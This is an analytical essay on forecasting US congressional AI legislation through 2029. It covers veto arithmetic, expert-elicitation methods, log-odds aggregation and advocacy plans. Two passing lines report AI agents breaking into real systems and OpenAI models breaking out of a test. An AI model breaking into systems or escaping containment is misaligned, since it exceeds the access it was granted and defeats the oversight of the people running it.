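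In November, Amodei offered a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. In December, Axios reported that David Sacks, who still advises Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would write rules for their own benefit. His reaction suggests that a request from industry may not be enough to win over the White House.

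The nearest deadline is for chip controls. On December 3, The Washington Sun reported that Congress was considering stricter limits on AI chip exports in the annual defense bill. According to the headline, lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval. Chip controls don't count as a binding AI measure, but they test the same process. In March, 29% of the lobbyists who answered The Canvass thought Congress was likely to pass them in 2026. If negotiators include them, most of those lobbyists will have been too pessimistic. If Trump's objection keeps them out, Congress will have had little leverage over him on AI, even with the defense bill.

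### The calendar to January 2029

Trump will be president for the whole of the next Congress. Democrats can hold hearings and bring bills to a vote without him, but a bill can become law only if he lets it or enough Republicans vote to override his veto.

| Date | Event | What it means for an AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Defense bill and other year-end votes | Last chance for text from the current Congress |
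| January 3, 2027 | New Congress begins | Sponsors must reintroduce unfinished bills |
| Spring and summer 2027 | First hearings and markups | Earliest realistic period for a new major bill |
| September 30, 2027 | Federal funding year ends | Spending talks can carry other provisions |
| December 2027 | Next defense bill | First year-end package under Democratic control |
| 2028 | Presidential and congressional campaigns | Less floor time, and more reason to stage votes for voters |
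| November 7, 2028 | Election | Winners may prefer to wait for the next president |
| November 2028 to January 3, 2029 | Lame duck | Last chance before all bills expire again |
| January 20, 2029 | New president takes office | The veto passes to someone else |

Congress has overridden roughly 4% of all vetoes and 15.5% of those since 1961. Neither rate applies directly to an AI safety bill, because congressional leaders may avoid sending Trump a bill he would veto, or may send one so that Republicans have to defend the veto before the 2028 election. A vote held for that purpose could make a law seem close when neither the House nor the Senate expects one.

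The defense bill offers more leverage, because a veto would also block military programs that many Republicans support, and Congress overrode Trump's veto of a defense bill in his first term. The White House can still ask its allies to keep an AI provision out of the final text. Democrats will have more control over that text in December 2027 than they have now.

### What people expect for 2027 and 2028

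Most published forecasts predict more hearings and stronger proposals, but they are vaguer about new laws. Omer Tene, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, told Bracy that he expected "renewed momentum for AI regulation", drawing on rules in states such as California and New York. Several large Washington law firms have begun hiring lawyers to help clients handle congressional investigations. The hiring is more convincing than an optimistic quote because it costs money, but the firms are preparing for subpoenas, which Democrats can issue without the president's approval, rather than for new laws. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) also predicts closer scrutiny of the industry and notes that Trump keeps his veto.

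Hashim's forecast is the most specific. He suspects that Congress will pass a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models "in the first few months of next year". It is unclear whether by "passes" he means that the bill will become law, but he does argue that Trump might sign it. He writes that Trump may blame his advisers for the defeat and replace them, while AI companies soften their opposition to avoid offending the new majority.

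Londono expects the veto to push Congress toward a lighter law. Smith thinks the election could bring a federal standard but won't end the differences among state laws. Haven, who wants strong rules, worries that the industry will use its money and access to win Democrats back, as it has before.

Nobody knows what Trump would sign. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president, and House Republicans have generally followed his lead. But he signed the accord two weeks after calling AI dangers a hoax, and a White House body has since told the leading developers to hire outside auditors. A bill that put the accord's promises into law might let him claim credit, but requiring federal approval before each release would be a much larger reversal.

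The figures below are invented to show why a stronger bill might have worse odds than a weaker one, even in a Democratic Congress. A bill's chance of becoming law is the chance that it reaches Trump multiplied by the chance that he signs it or Congress overrides his veto. The table counts a bill that becomes law without his signature as signed.

| Bill | Reaches Trump | Trump signs | Override if vetoed | Becomes law |
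|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory approval of top models | 40% | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| Accord's promises made binding | 45% | 70% | 10% | 33% |

The approval bill's chance of becoming law is 0.40 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.11, or 11%. Raising its chance of reaching Trump from 40% to 60% would increase that only to 17%, while raising the chance that he signs it from 20% to 50% would increase it to 22%. Anyone forecasting whether Congress will enact licensing or mandatory testing by 2029 should therefore watch the White House more closely than most coverage of the new majorities does.

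Preemption could change the odds at both stages. In September, California enacted rules for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors, along with more than a dozen other AI laws. Each new state law gives companies more reason to want a federal one, and Trump has wanted to override state rules since 2025. Democrats could accept limited preemption in exchange for mandatory testing. That bargain would attract some Republicans and perhaps the president, but lose Democrats who oppose giving up state protections. Hashim expects the larger majority to insist on narrower preemption, which would make the bargain less attractive to Trump.

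### Did the alarm fail?

There is a good case that the window for binding AI regulation has closed. In September the leaders of the largest AI companies asked for oversight, AI agents had broken into real systems, and senators had bills ready, but Congress went home without passing them. Policy windows tend to close quickly, as the one for AI guardrails did after 2023, and the accord may have helped to close this one by making the problem seem solved.

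The counterargument is that twelve weeks is too short a test. The three earlier laws that placed lasting controls on an industry or a technology after a shock took 240, 360 and 674 days. Counting from Amodei's appeal on September 12, 2026, the same delays would put an AI law on May 10, 2027, September 7, 2027 or July 17, 2028, all within the next Congress.

The delay so far should barely change a forecast. Suppose that in mid-September the alarm had a 20% chance of leading to a law within two years, and that one in ten such laws would have passed within the first twelve weeks. After twelve weeks without one, the chance is:

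(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80) = 18%

If 60% of such laws would have passed within a year and none has passed by September 2027, the chance falls to 9%. Most of the evidence about whether the alarm failed will therefore come next year. These figures don't account for the election, which is a separate reason to raise the estimate.

Many shocks never produced a law, so the range of 240 to 674 days should not be read as a schedule. The Dodd-Frank Act is also a poor guide to a Congress facing a hostile president, because Democrats passed it when they held the White House and both chambers. Sarbanes-Oxley is more encouraging for advocates of AI rules, since a Democratic Senate and a Republican House agreed on it and a Republican president signed it.

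The alarm did not produce quick legislation, but it may still produce some. If a revised bill attracts several Republican cosponsors early in 2027 and goes to markup before the summer, that would suggest Congress is moving at its usual pace after a shock. If Democrats hold hearings until autumn without agreeing on a text, the comparison with 2023 will seem more apt.

The chances of a binding law may depend heavily on whether another serious incident occurs. Schatz said in September that the Senate should return early if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election, and otherwise take up the issue in the lame-duck session. No such event brought the Senate back early. If a serious incident happens in 2027, senators will have several drafts to work from, as they did when WorldCom disclosed its fraud in 2002.

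## How to question insiders and combine their answers with base rates

Most published forecasts for the next Congress come from articles and interviews, where people rarely specify which law they mean, by what date it will pass, or how likely it is. A forecaster can do better by privately asking a dozen or so insiders the same precise questions and having them answer in percentages. Researchers have tested most of the steps below in other fields, under the name "expert elicitation". The hardest part is deciding how far the insiders' answers should move the estimate away from the base rate.

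### Methods from other fields

In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers, and answer again, moving toward a consensus over several rounds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies of AI's future and notes that the method tends to be slow and to lose participants. Consensus is also a doubtful goal for a panel of Republicans and Democrats, because their disagreements may be informative.

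The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") does not require experts to reach a consensus. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains the steps. Each expert studies the questions and makes a private estimate. The experts then see each other's estimates under codenames and discuss them with a facilitator, who tries to clear up misunderstandings and get people to share evidence. Finally, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organizers average those.

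Discussion can correct large mistakes. In one exercise, a group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Their first estimates averaged 10.16 because one person's guess was far too high. After they discussed the question, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14.

Discussion may help less with questions about politics. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour IDEA workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. The policy experts' average was 40% and the forecasters' was 28%, and the discussion hardly changed anyone's answer. So if busy aides will only fill in a form, skipping the discussion may not make their forecasts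 much worse.

A third method, from the risk analyst Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. For each question, an expert states a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) describes two scores, one for how closely the results match those percentages and one for how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and is zero if the first is too low.

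*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reviews 45 cases, and Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of them. But the comparison tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, so it probably overstated their advantage. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites evidence that equal weights do about as well or only slightly worse. Equal weights are the sensible default for a first panel of Washington insiders.

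### Percentages and overconfidence

Asking for percentages avoids the guesswork that The Canvass's verbal answers required, but it doesn't make people less overconfident.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian national security officials, most of them about current facts. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. About two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. They were about as overconfident when they answered in words as when they answered in numbers.

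Spending about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence made officials' forecasts more accurate. Those who did this before they began had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who did not. A questionnaire for congressional aides could start with a similar page.

The officials were also more likely to believe false statements than to reject true ones. A forecaster can check for this by asking half the panel for the chance that Congress will pass a law and the other half for the chance that it won't. If the two averages add up to much more than 100%, the panelists are leaning toward whichever outcome they were asked about.

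### Writing the questions

A stranger should be able to settle the question from public records, without asking what its author meant. The RAND Forecasting Initiative question about AI law in 2025 is a good model because it lists both what counts and what doesn't. It would still help to add borderline cases, such as a law that lets an agency require tests but doesn't oblige it to. Hemming and colleagues recommend having at least two specialists from outside the panel review the draft question. A former committee lawyer would be a good reviewer for a question about an AI bill.

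The forecaster should ask about several dates, because the answer for a single deadline can't show whether an insider expects a law in the December 2027 defense bill or thinks the chance is the same every month. Alternatively, the forecaster can ask for the dates by which the chance of a law reaches 25%, 50% and 75%. If the hazard rate is constant and the 25% date is two years away, the 50% date is 4.8 years away and the 75% date is 9.6 years away. An insider whose 50% date comes only a few months after the 25% date must have a particular event in mind, and the forecaster should ask what it is. Insiders should also be able to answer "never", because many bills never pass in any form.

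It also helps to ask about each stage of the process, since no insider sees all of them equally well. The answers can also be checked against each other. Suppose an aide gives a 60% chance that a committee will approve a separate bill, then 55% that one chamber passes it, 30% that both do, and 45% that it survives the president:

0.60 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.45 = 4.5%

If the same aide had put the overall chance at 15%, the two estimates would conflict. The aide may not have thought through the steps, or may expect the text to pass inside a larger bill. The lower figure isn't always more accurate, because people can easily underestimate the odds of passing the later stages. A bill that has already passed one chamber usually has stronger support than the bill they are picturing today.

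Conditional questions ask how likely a law is if something else happens first. Their main advantage is that the forecaster can use different people for different parts of the answer. Suppose insiders give a 20% chance of a serious AI incident by 2029, and a 30% chance of a law if there is one and 8% if there isn't. The total is:

0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.08 = 12.4%

If security researchers put the chance of an incident at 40%, the forecaster can use that figure and keep the insiders' views about Congress, which makes the total 16.8%.

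The answers don't show what causes a law to pass. Insiders might give a bill a 50% chance if the president endorses it and 5% if he doesn't, but part of that gap would be due to presidents' liking to endorse bills that are about to pass anyway. Winning an endorsement would therefore probably raise the chance by less than 45 points.

### Choosing the panel and collecting answers

Hemming and colleagues recommend a panel of 10 to 20 people, since groups gain little accuracy beyond about 12. They also warn that seniority, publications and reputation are poor guides to who will judge well. Variety among the panelists matters more than these credentials. A panel of 16 could have four committee aides, four leadership aides, two aides from members' own offices, four lobbyists or advocates, and two former White House officials, with each group split evenly between the parties.

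Each insider should answer before hearing from the others. Hemming and colleagues also advise holding back background data until after the first round, because people tend to stick close to any number they have just seen. If the form mentions that Congress passes 2% of bills, many answers will probably land near 2% and add little to the base rate.

Questioning Washington insiders raises problems that don't arise with starfish experts. An aide who reveals that a senator plans to block a bill could lose their job, and a lobbyist may use the discussion to persuade people. Written discussion under codenames reduces both risks, though a codename won't protect someone who mentions a fact that only one office knows. The organizers should therefore let people give a probability without explaining it.

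### Test questions

The panel should also answer some questions that will resolve within weeks or months, so that the forecaster can compare their probabilities with results before relying on them. In December 2026, for example, they could be asked:

- Will the final defense bill contain new limits on AI chip exports?
- Will a farm bill become law by January 3, 2027?
- Will a member reintroduce the FRONTIER Act by February 28?
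- Will the House create an AI select committee with the power to send bills to the floor by March 31?
- Will a Senate committee hold a markup of a bill requiring outside tests of AI models by June 30?

Test questions are less informative when one event can decide many of them. In 2023, the fight over the House speakership delayed almost every bill the staff had expected to pass. Calleo studied this problem in three sets of questions, on political violence, terrorism and conflict, and the economy. By the study's baseline estimates, 18 to 21 related questions gave only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Ignoring the overlap can make good forecasters look bad, because one surprise counts against them many times. The list above includes a farm bill because a mix of subjects reduces the overlap.

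Even a good set of test questions can't show which insiders are best. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation* cites a calculation that detecting a calibration difference of 0.1 takes 1,546 judgments. Sixteen people answering 20 questions each provide 320. That may be enough to show that the whole panel is much too optimistic, but not to rank its members.

### A model questionnaire

This questionnaire is about one ambitious AI measure, mandatory outside testing of the most capable models. It starts with the definition.

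*The event happens if Congress enacts a statute that requires at least one developer to have an AI model tested or audited by people outside the company. The duty must apply because of the model's abilities, the computing power used to train it, or the developer's size. Violations must carry a penalty or allow the government to stop the model's release. A law counts if the president signs it, if it takes effect without a signature, or if Congress overrides a veto. It counts inside a larger bill, and even if the duty starts later.*

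*Voluntary tests, tests by the developer's own staff, executive orders, and rules that cover only models the government buys do not count. Nor does a law that allows an agency to require tests without obliging it to. Three lawyers, named in advance, will settle disputes by majority vote.*

1. What is the chance that this happens by December 31, 2027? By January 3, 2029? By December 31, 2030? For each date, give the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, then your best guess.
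2. By what date does the chance reach 25%? 50%? 75%? You may answer "never".
3. What is the chance that a committee approves a separate bill with this requirement by January 3, 2029?
4. If a committee does, what is the chance that at least one chamber passes the bill by then? If one chamber does, what is the chance that both pass the same text?
5. If both pass it, what is the chance that the president lets it become law? If he vetoes it, what is the chance of an override?
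6. What is the chance that the requirement becomes law by January 3, 2029 inside a defense, spending or other larger bill?
7. What is the chance that, by June 30, 2028, a federal agency attributes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage to an AI system? What is the chance of the law by January 3, 2029 if that happens? If it doesn't?
8. What is the chance of the law by January 3, 2029 if the president publicly asks for mandatory outside testing during 2027? If he doesn't?
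9. If no such law has passed by January 20, 2029, what is the chance of one by the end of 2030 if Democrats hold the White House and both chambers? If Republicans do? If control is divided?
10. What starting figure did you use before considering this particular bill, and where did it come from?
11. Do you work on this subject, and what result would your employer prefer? Which people or publications most influenced your answers?

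The test questions come last. Question 1 asks for the lowest and highest figures first because, according to Hemming and colleagues, this makes people consider why they might be wrong before they settle on a best guess.

The whole form might take half an hour. An aide with only five minutes should answer questions 1, 7 and 11. Repeating the form every three months with the same people would show who changes their mind when something happens, which a survey of different volunteers each time can't show.

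### What weaker evidence can contribute

Several people have already asked Washington insiders about AI, so a forecaster can build on their work. Most of them wanted to know what insiders think or want rather than what insiders expect Congress to do.

In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil, who was working on AI policy for the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* records his account of them to an interviewer called hath. Wasil explained the dangers of advanced AI, discussed ideas such as licensing, and answered basic questions. Most of the staff were fairly junior, and they were more open to the subject than he had expected, but he noted that staff are supposed to be polite to visitors. About 10% of offices were thinking of introducing a bill or helping with someone else's.

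He did not report asking anyone for a date or a probability. Forecasters also can't apply the 10% to all of Congress, because the people he met had answered an email about AI. His most useful observation for forecasting was that many staff worried about extinction but had no plans to work on it and didn't expect their bosses to. He concluded that it is "very hard to get Congress to do anything".

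*What Washington Says About AGI* covers every member of Congress, but only through their public statements. Its author had one AI model search for what each member had said about AI and another score how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. The search found no substantial quotes from 151 members. Roughly 20 seemed to take AGI seriously, but seven of those, judging by their descriptions, were mainly or only concerned about losing a race with China. Those seven might vote against a testing law because it could slow American companies. The author spot-checked the results and called the scores noisy. The scores are a decent guide to whom to interview, but they contain no forecasts.

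Washington insiders surveyed in 2026 were more likely to want regulation of AI than of cryptocurrency, but less likely to expect a law on it. The consulting firm Penta surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers, senior staff and "opinion formers" between February and April. In its *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026), 51% put AI among the three areas most in need of more federal regulation, and cryptocurrency came second with 34%. Yet in April, 37% of the staff who answered The Canvass thought a cryptocurrency market bill was likely to pass, compared with 11% for a federal AI framework (Punchbowl News).

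Penta also scored 161 candidates in the June 2 primaries from −100 (most in favor of restricting AI) to +100 (most against) and simulated the elections 10,000 times. The likely winners averaged −15, with a range of only −20 to −10. That range reflects uncertainty about who would win, but not errors in the scores or the chance that members will vote differently once their leaders and the president take a position.

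Another survey of preferences, by CNCT Capitol Pulse, found that 57% of congressional aides wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules, and 37% wanted only federal ones (HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*). This helps in guessing which compromises could win votes, but not when lawmakers will agree to one.

The best precedent is a 2023 workshop that Metaculus ran with the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. About 20 forecasters and specialists took part, and five or six answered a typical question. They gave probabilities by date, such as 15% by 2027 for limits on the computing power used for AI training and 15% by 2026 for mandatory reporting of large training runs.

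The participants also put the chance of limits on computing power by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first and 10% if it didn't. They evidently thought a catastrophe would make limits much more likely, but that limits probably still wouldn't come by 2025, and there were no such limits by then.

The workshop also shows how much can go wrong with definitions. If both questions about computing power meant the same limits, the forecasts of 10% and 30% by 2025 are consistent with 15% by 2027 only if the chance of a catastrophe in time was 25% or less. The definition of a catastrophe depended on whether senior officials of certain countries expressed concern in public, so people could easily disagree about whether one had occurred. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report large training runs, so whether the 15% forecast on reporting was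 too low depends on whether an executive order counted.

| Evidence | People covered | What it measured | Gave dates? | Gave probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil's meetings, 2023 | 50–70 meetings with staff | Interest and concerns | No | No |
| *What Washington Says About AGI* | Members of Congress | Attitudes in public statements | No | No |
| Penta, 2026 | 2,060 policymakers, staff and others | Areas most in need of regulation | No | No |
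| Capitol Pulse | Congressional aides | Preferred level of government | No | No |
| Metaculus workshop, 2023 | About 20 forecasters and specialists | Chances of particular policies | Yes | Yes |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer project in which a panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public regularly answers a similar question. The panelists estimate the chance that a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. But a restriction by a foreign government would also count, and few of the panelists are likely to work near Congress.

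### Averaging the insiders

The forecaster then has to combine the insiders' probabilities into one. An ordinary average works, but it barely changes if an insider says 2% instead of 1%, although that doubles the probability. Averaging the log-odds avoids this. An event's log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If one insider says 1% and another says 20%, the ordinary average is 10.5%. Their log-odds are −4.60 and −1.39, which average −2.99, and that converts back to a probability of about 5%.

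In log-odds, an answer of 0% is minus infinity, so a single such answer would make the panel's combined forecast 0%. The simplest fix is to treat any answer below, say, 0.5% as 0.5%.

Twenty insiders are usually worth much less than twenty independent opinions, because they read the same newsletters and talk to the same aides. If *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors, a standard formula from survey statistics puts the effective number of opinions among *n* people at:

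*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the errors of 20 people have a correlation of 0.3, their average forecast is about as informative as the average of three independent forecasts. Adding 80 more people with the same connections would only raise that number to 3.3, so it is better to find a few people with different sources.

Question 11 helps find the overlaps. Suppose 12 lobbyists all say 40% because they heard it from the same committee aide, while eight people with separate sources say 10%. The log-odds average of all 20 is 25%. If the 12 lobbyists count as one person, the average falls to 12%.

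### Moving the average toward or away from the base rate

When people have different evidence, their average can be too cautious. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives an example. A coin has an unknown bias, and every possible bias is equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip, and both flips are heads. Each expert should report a two-thirds chance of heads on the next flip, but someone who knew about both flips would say three-quarters. Forecasters call the adjustment from two-thirds to three-quarters "extremizing". If both experts had seen the same flip, two-thirds would have been right. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) states the general rule that the less the experts' information overlaps, the more the forecaster should extremize.

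*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) treats extremizing as moving a forecast away from the base rate. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%. People often describe extremizing as moving away from 50%, which can be badly wrong for rare events such as new laws.

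The choice matters a lot for AI bills. Suppose the base rate is 10% and two insiders each say 30%. If each moved from 10% to 30% because of separate private evidence, each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 3.86, from 1/9 to 3/7. Together they justify odds of 1/9 × 3.86 × 3.86, or a probability of 62%. Doubling the distance from 50% in log-odds would instead lower the forecast from 30% to 15.5%, even though both insiders' evidence made passage more likely.

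The 62% applies only if the insiders' evidence is separate, and for most insiders it isn't. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the average of close collaborators needs little extremizing, and Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information can justify moving back toward the base rate. Two lobbyists in the same coalition should count as collaborators. A Republican leadership aide and a Democratic senator's chief of staff might each know something the other doesn't, and if both raise their estimates for different reasons, the forecaster has reason to go above their average.

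### Combining insiders with the base rate

Suppose the base rate for a law by some date is 10%, the insiders' average is 30%, and the forecaster gives the base rate a weight of 0.6 and the insiders 0.4. The combined log-odds are:

0.6 × ln(0.10/0.90) + 0.4 × ln(0.30/0.70) = −1.32 − 0.34 = −1.66

To convert this back into a probability:

1 / (1 + e^1.66) = 16%

The forecaster starts at the base rate and moves 40% of the way to the insiders' figure, measured in log-odds. A weight of 1 would accept their figure, and a weight above 1 would move past it, further from the base rate.

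The weight should depend on how soon the question resolves, how accurate these insiders have been, and what they gain from being believed. The weights in the next table are judgments, and the 10% and 30% stay fixed to show how much the choice of weight matters.

| Situation | Weight on insiders | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Vote due within weeks, good record, no stake | 0.8 | 25% |
| Balanced panel, short record, deadline in two years | 0.4 | 16% |
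| Same panel, deadline in ten years | 0.2 | 13% |
| Bill's sponsor talking to reporters | 0.1 | 11% |

Access to lawmakers should help forecasters most when a vote is near. Over ten years, whether binding AI regulation passes depends on elections and incidents that nobody in Congress can foresee.

An insider's stake in the outcome should reduce the weight given to their answer only when the answer serves that stake. If a lobbyist whose clients want a testing law puts its chance at 30%, that number may be partly salesmanship, but if the same lobbyist privately says 5%, that deserves more weight than a neutral person's 5%. Knapp's warning about preemption was more informative than his optimism for much the same reason.

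Friedman's results suggest that even a weight of 0.4 could be too high. In log-odds, the officials' 90% answers were about eight times as far from 50% as the outcomes justified, and their 10% answers about three times, which would imply weights of roughly 0.13 and 0.34. But those officials were answering quickly, and many didn't work on the subjects they were asked about. A committee aide asked about the committee's own schedule should do better.

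There is also a good argument for giving an insider's answer more weight. An insider who started at 10% and moved to 30% because of private knowledge has already taken the base rate into account, so averaging the 30% with the base rate counts the base rate twice. Question 10 is included to get this starting figure. Insiders who give a sensible one should get more weight than those who seem to have based their answer on the mood among their colleagues.

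### If the weights are guesses

A skeptic can say that the 16% is no more scientific than the weights behind it, which nobody has measured for AI bills. In principle, a forecaster could estimate them by finding the weights on insiders' forecasts and base rates that would have best predicted the results of past bills. But that would take many fairly independent bills, including a good number that passed, and no public record has that many insider forecasts in percentages.

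People who don't choose a weight still use one implicitly, though. A journalist who reports that insiders expect a law has in effect given them a weight of 1, and someone who dismisses them as biased has given them a weight of 0. The calculation at least shows the weight, so a critic can change it and see how the forecast changes.

In this example, the choice of weight matters less than the choice of base rate. Weights from 0.2 to 0.6 give estimates from 13% to 20%. Keeping the weight at 0.4 and changing the base rate from 3% to 20%, a range well within what reasonable reference classes for AI laws would give, changes the estimate from 8% to 24%. The workshop on government-led AI projects had the same difficulty. Its organizers gave participants five reference classes of past technologies, in which the government had led between 23% and 78% of projects. A forecaster with limited time should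 spend more of it on choosing the reference class than on refining the weights.

The weight given to insiders matters much more when their estimate is far from the base rate. If the base rate is 3% and well-placed insiders say 70%, giving the insiders a weight of 0.2 produces a forecast of 7%, while a weight of 0.6 produces 29%. Before combining numbers that far apart, a forecaster should find out what the insiders think they know. If they name a scheduled vote or agreed text, the forecaster can check it and should then use the base rate for bills that have reached that stage. If they can only say that the mood has changed, the lower weight is safer.

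The forecaster should write down the weights before seeing the insiders' answers. Otherwise, someone who hopes for a law could see an insider average of 30% and raise the panel's weight to 0.6.

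## Plans that depend on a law by a certain date

Several plans for making advanced AI safer need governments to act before AI becomes much more dangerous, usually by about 2029. Under simple assumptions, a binding US law has a 30% to 60% chance of passing in time. Those odds fall if the law's duties start a year or more after the president signs it, and rise if alarming AI incidents push Congress to act. A better forecast is worth getting only if it could change which plan a planner chooses.

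### Why the date matters

Suppose two forecasters both give mandatory outside testing a 60% chance of becoming law by 2036, but one gives it a 25% chance by the end of 2028 and the other gives it 5%. Someone who expects dangerous systems in 2029 should plan very differently depending on which forecaster is right.

A late law may also be harder to enforce, because by then the armed forces and much of the economy could depend on the companies it regulates. But an early law that covers models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power may cover the wrong models two years later.

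### Plans and the dates they assume

The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that began working in Washington in 2023, wanted the government to have a "stop button for AI". Its proposed law would have licensed advanced systems, monitored AI hardware and let a federal authority shut down the most advanced AI development in an emergency. In 2025 the Center rewrote the bill to rely more on private auditors, hoping Republicans would like it better. The Center's *Model Legislation* also offered three "bite-sized" policies for congressional offices that found the full bill too much.

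The Center did not expect Congress to pass its bill soon. It wanted to have a finished text and friendly staff in place when a disaster or public alarm made lawmakers look for a bill. Its leaders believed that AI safety groups had wasted the alarm of spring 2023 because they had neither a text nor friendly staff ready. In two years the Center held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices accepted its changes to their bills, but none of those bills passed.

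The Center for AI Policy announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that it was closing for lack of funding, more than a year before the alarm of September 2026. A group that waits for a crisis has to pay its staff until one comes, which would have cost the Center at least $1.6 million a year.

If major AI shocks come every two years on average, the chance of at least one within two years is 63%. If having a bill ready raises the chance that a shock leads to a law from 20% to 25%, two years of work raises the chance of a law by about three percentage points. That seems cheap at $3.2 million, but nobody has measured the effect of having a bill ready. In September 2026 senators had several bills without the Center's help and still could not agree on one.

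ControlAI, a campaign group, has a more ambitious goal, an international ban on superintelligence. Its leaders, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, estimate in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that about $50 million a year would give them a "concrete chance" of achieving it "in the next few years". According to a footnote in another version of the plan, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, its probabilities come "mostly" from gut feeling. A reader objected that this version gives no reason why one of its estimates should be 30% and not 3% or 0.3%.

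The best evidence for the campaign is how quickly it has recruited politicians. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compared ControlAI's UK work with eight other British campaigns and concluded that more funding would be "among the most cost-effective interventions available" for people who take the risk of extinction seriously. Miotti says that more than 130 lawmakers now support ControlAI's campaigns and argues that each lawmaker who joins makes the next easier to recruit. In the United States, ControlAI has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025.

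But supporting a campaign is much less politically risky for a British lawmaker than voting for a ban would be for an American senator, who would face the industry's money and the argument that China will not stop. When the Center for AI Policy raised a ban or a pause with congressional aides, it usually got blank stares and the meeting soon ended. Attitudes have changed since then. In September 2026, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. That is fast progress, but a bill with no scheduled vote is still far from becoming law, and an international ban would also require other countries to join.

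The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a more detailed plan in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized the plan's aim as delaying superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, Congress passes a minor transparency law in 2027 and AI dominates the 2028 presidential election. The United States and China then agree to inspect each other's data centers and publish their AI research. Without that agreement, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030.

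Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, defends the plan by arguing that political change often happens in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready will shape the result. It adds that even people who reject the plan can use it as a minimum standard for judging others. The essay concedes that America "makes only good choices" in the story, while other countries follow their own interests. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the politics needed more attention, and asked why the government wouldn't simply take over the AI companies if voters feared them that much.

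Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, doesn't expect the government to follow his advice. In August, a Lawfare interviewer noted that Kokotajlo now gave the plan an 18% chance, up from 15% before OpenAI's models broke out of a test. He had also lowered his estimate of the chance of an unrestrained race from 30% to 20%.

The scenario's dates leave little room for delay. The next president takes office in January 2029, and Astral Codex Ten says the technology for checking each country's data centers would take one to two years to get ready, so someone would have to start building it before the election. The 2030 date for superintelligence is the median forecast of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Kokotajlo's median is about 2028, which gives the next president only about an even chance of taking office before superintelligence arrives.

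Kokotajlo also told Lawfare that he regrets leaving serious domestic regulation out of the scenario, because it might be easier to achieve than a deal with China and would make that deal more likely. Adding it would make the plan depend on Congress in 2027 or 2028, when Trump can still veto a bill.

Anthropic also has a plan with a deadline, but its concern is China's progress in AI. *2028 AI leadership* argues that democracies can have a commanding lead over China in 2028 if policymakers "act now" to tighten controls on advanced chips. Chip controls have a better chance of passing than a ban, since many in Congress already support them. But a larger American lead would do nothing by itself to make American models safe.

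Other campaigners want donors to move money from research to advocacy. By one 2025 estimate, US AI governance had 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and some campaigners would prefer equal numbers or even three advocates per researcher. They argue that researchers have already found many useful safety measures, that companies won't adopt them voluntarily, and that Congress won't require them unless someone keeps asking. Several of them have run advocacy groups, so donors should take into account that they may be biased.

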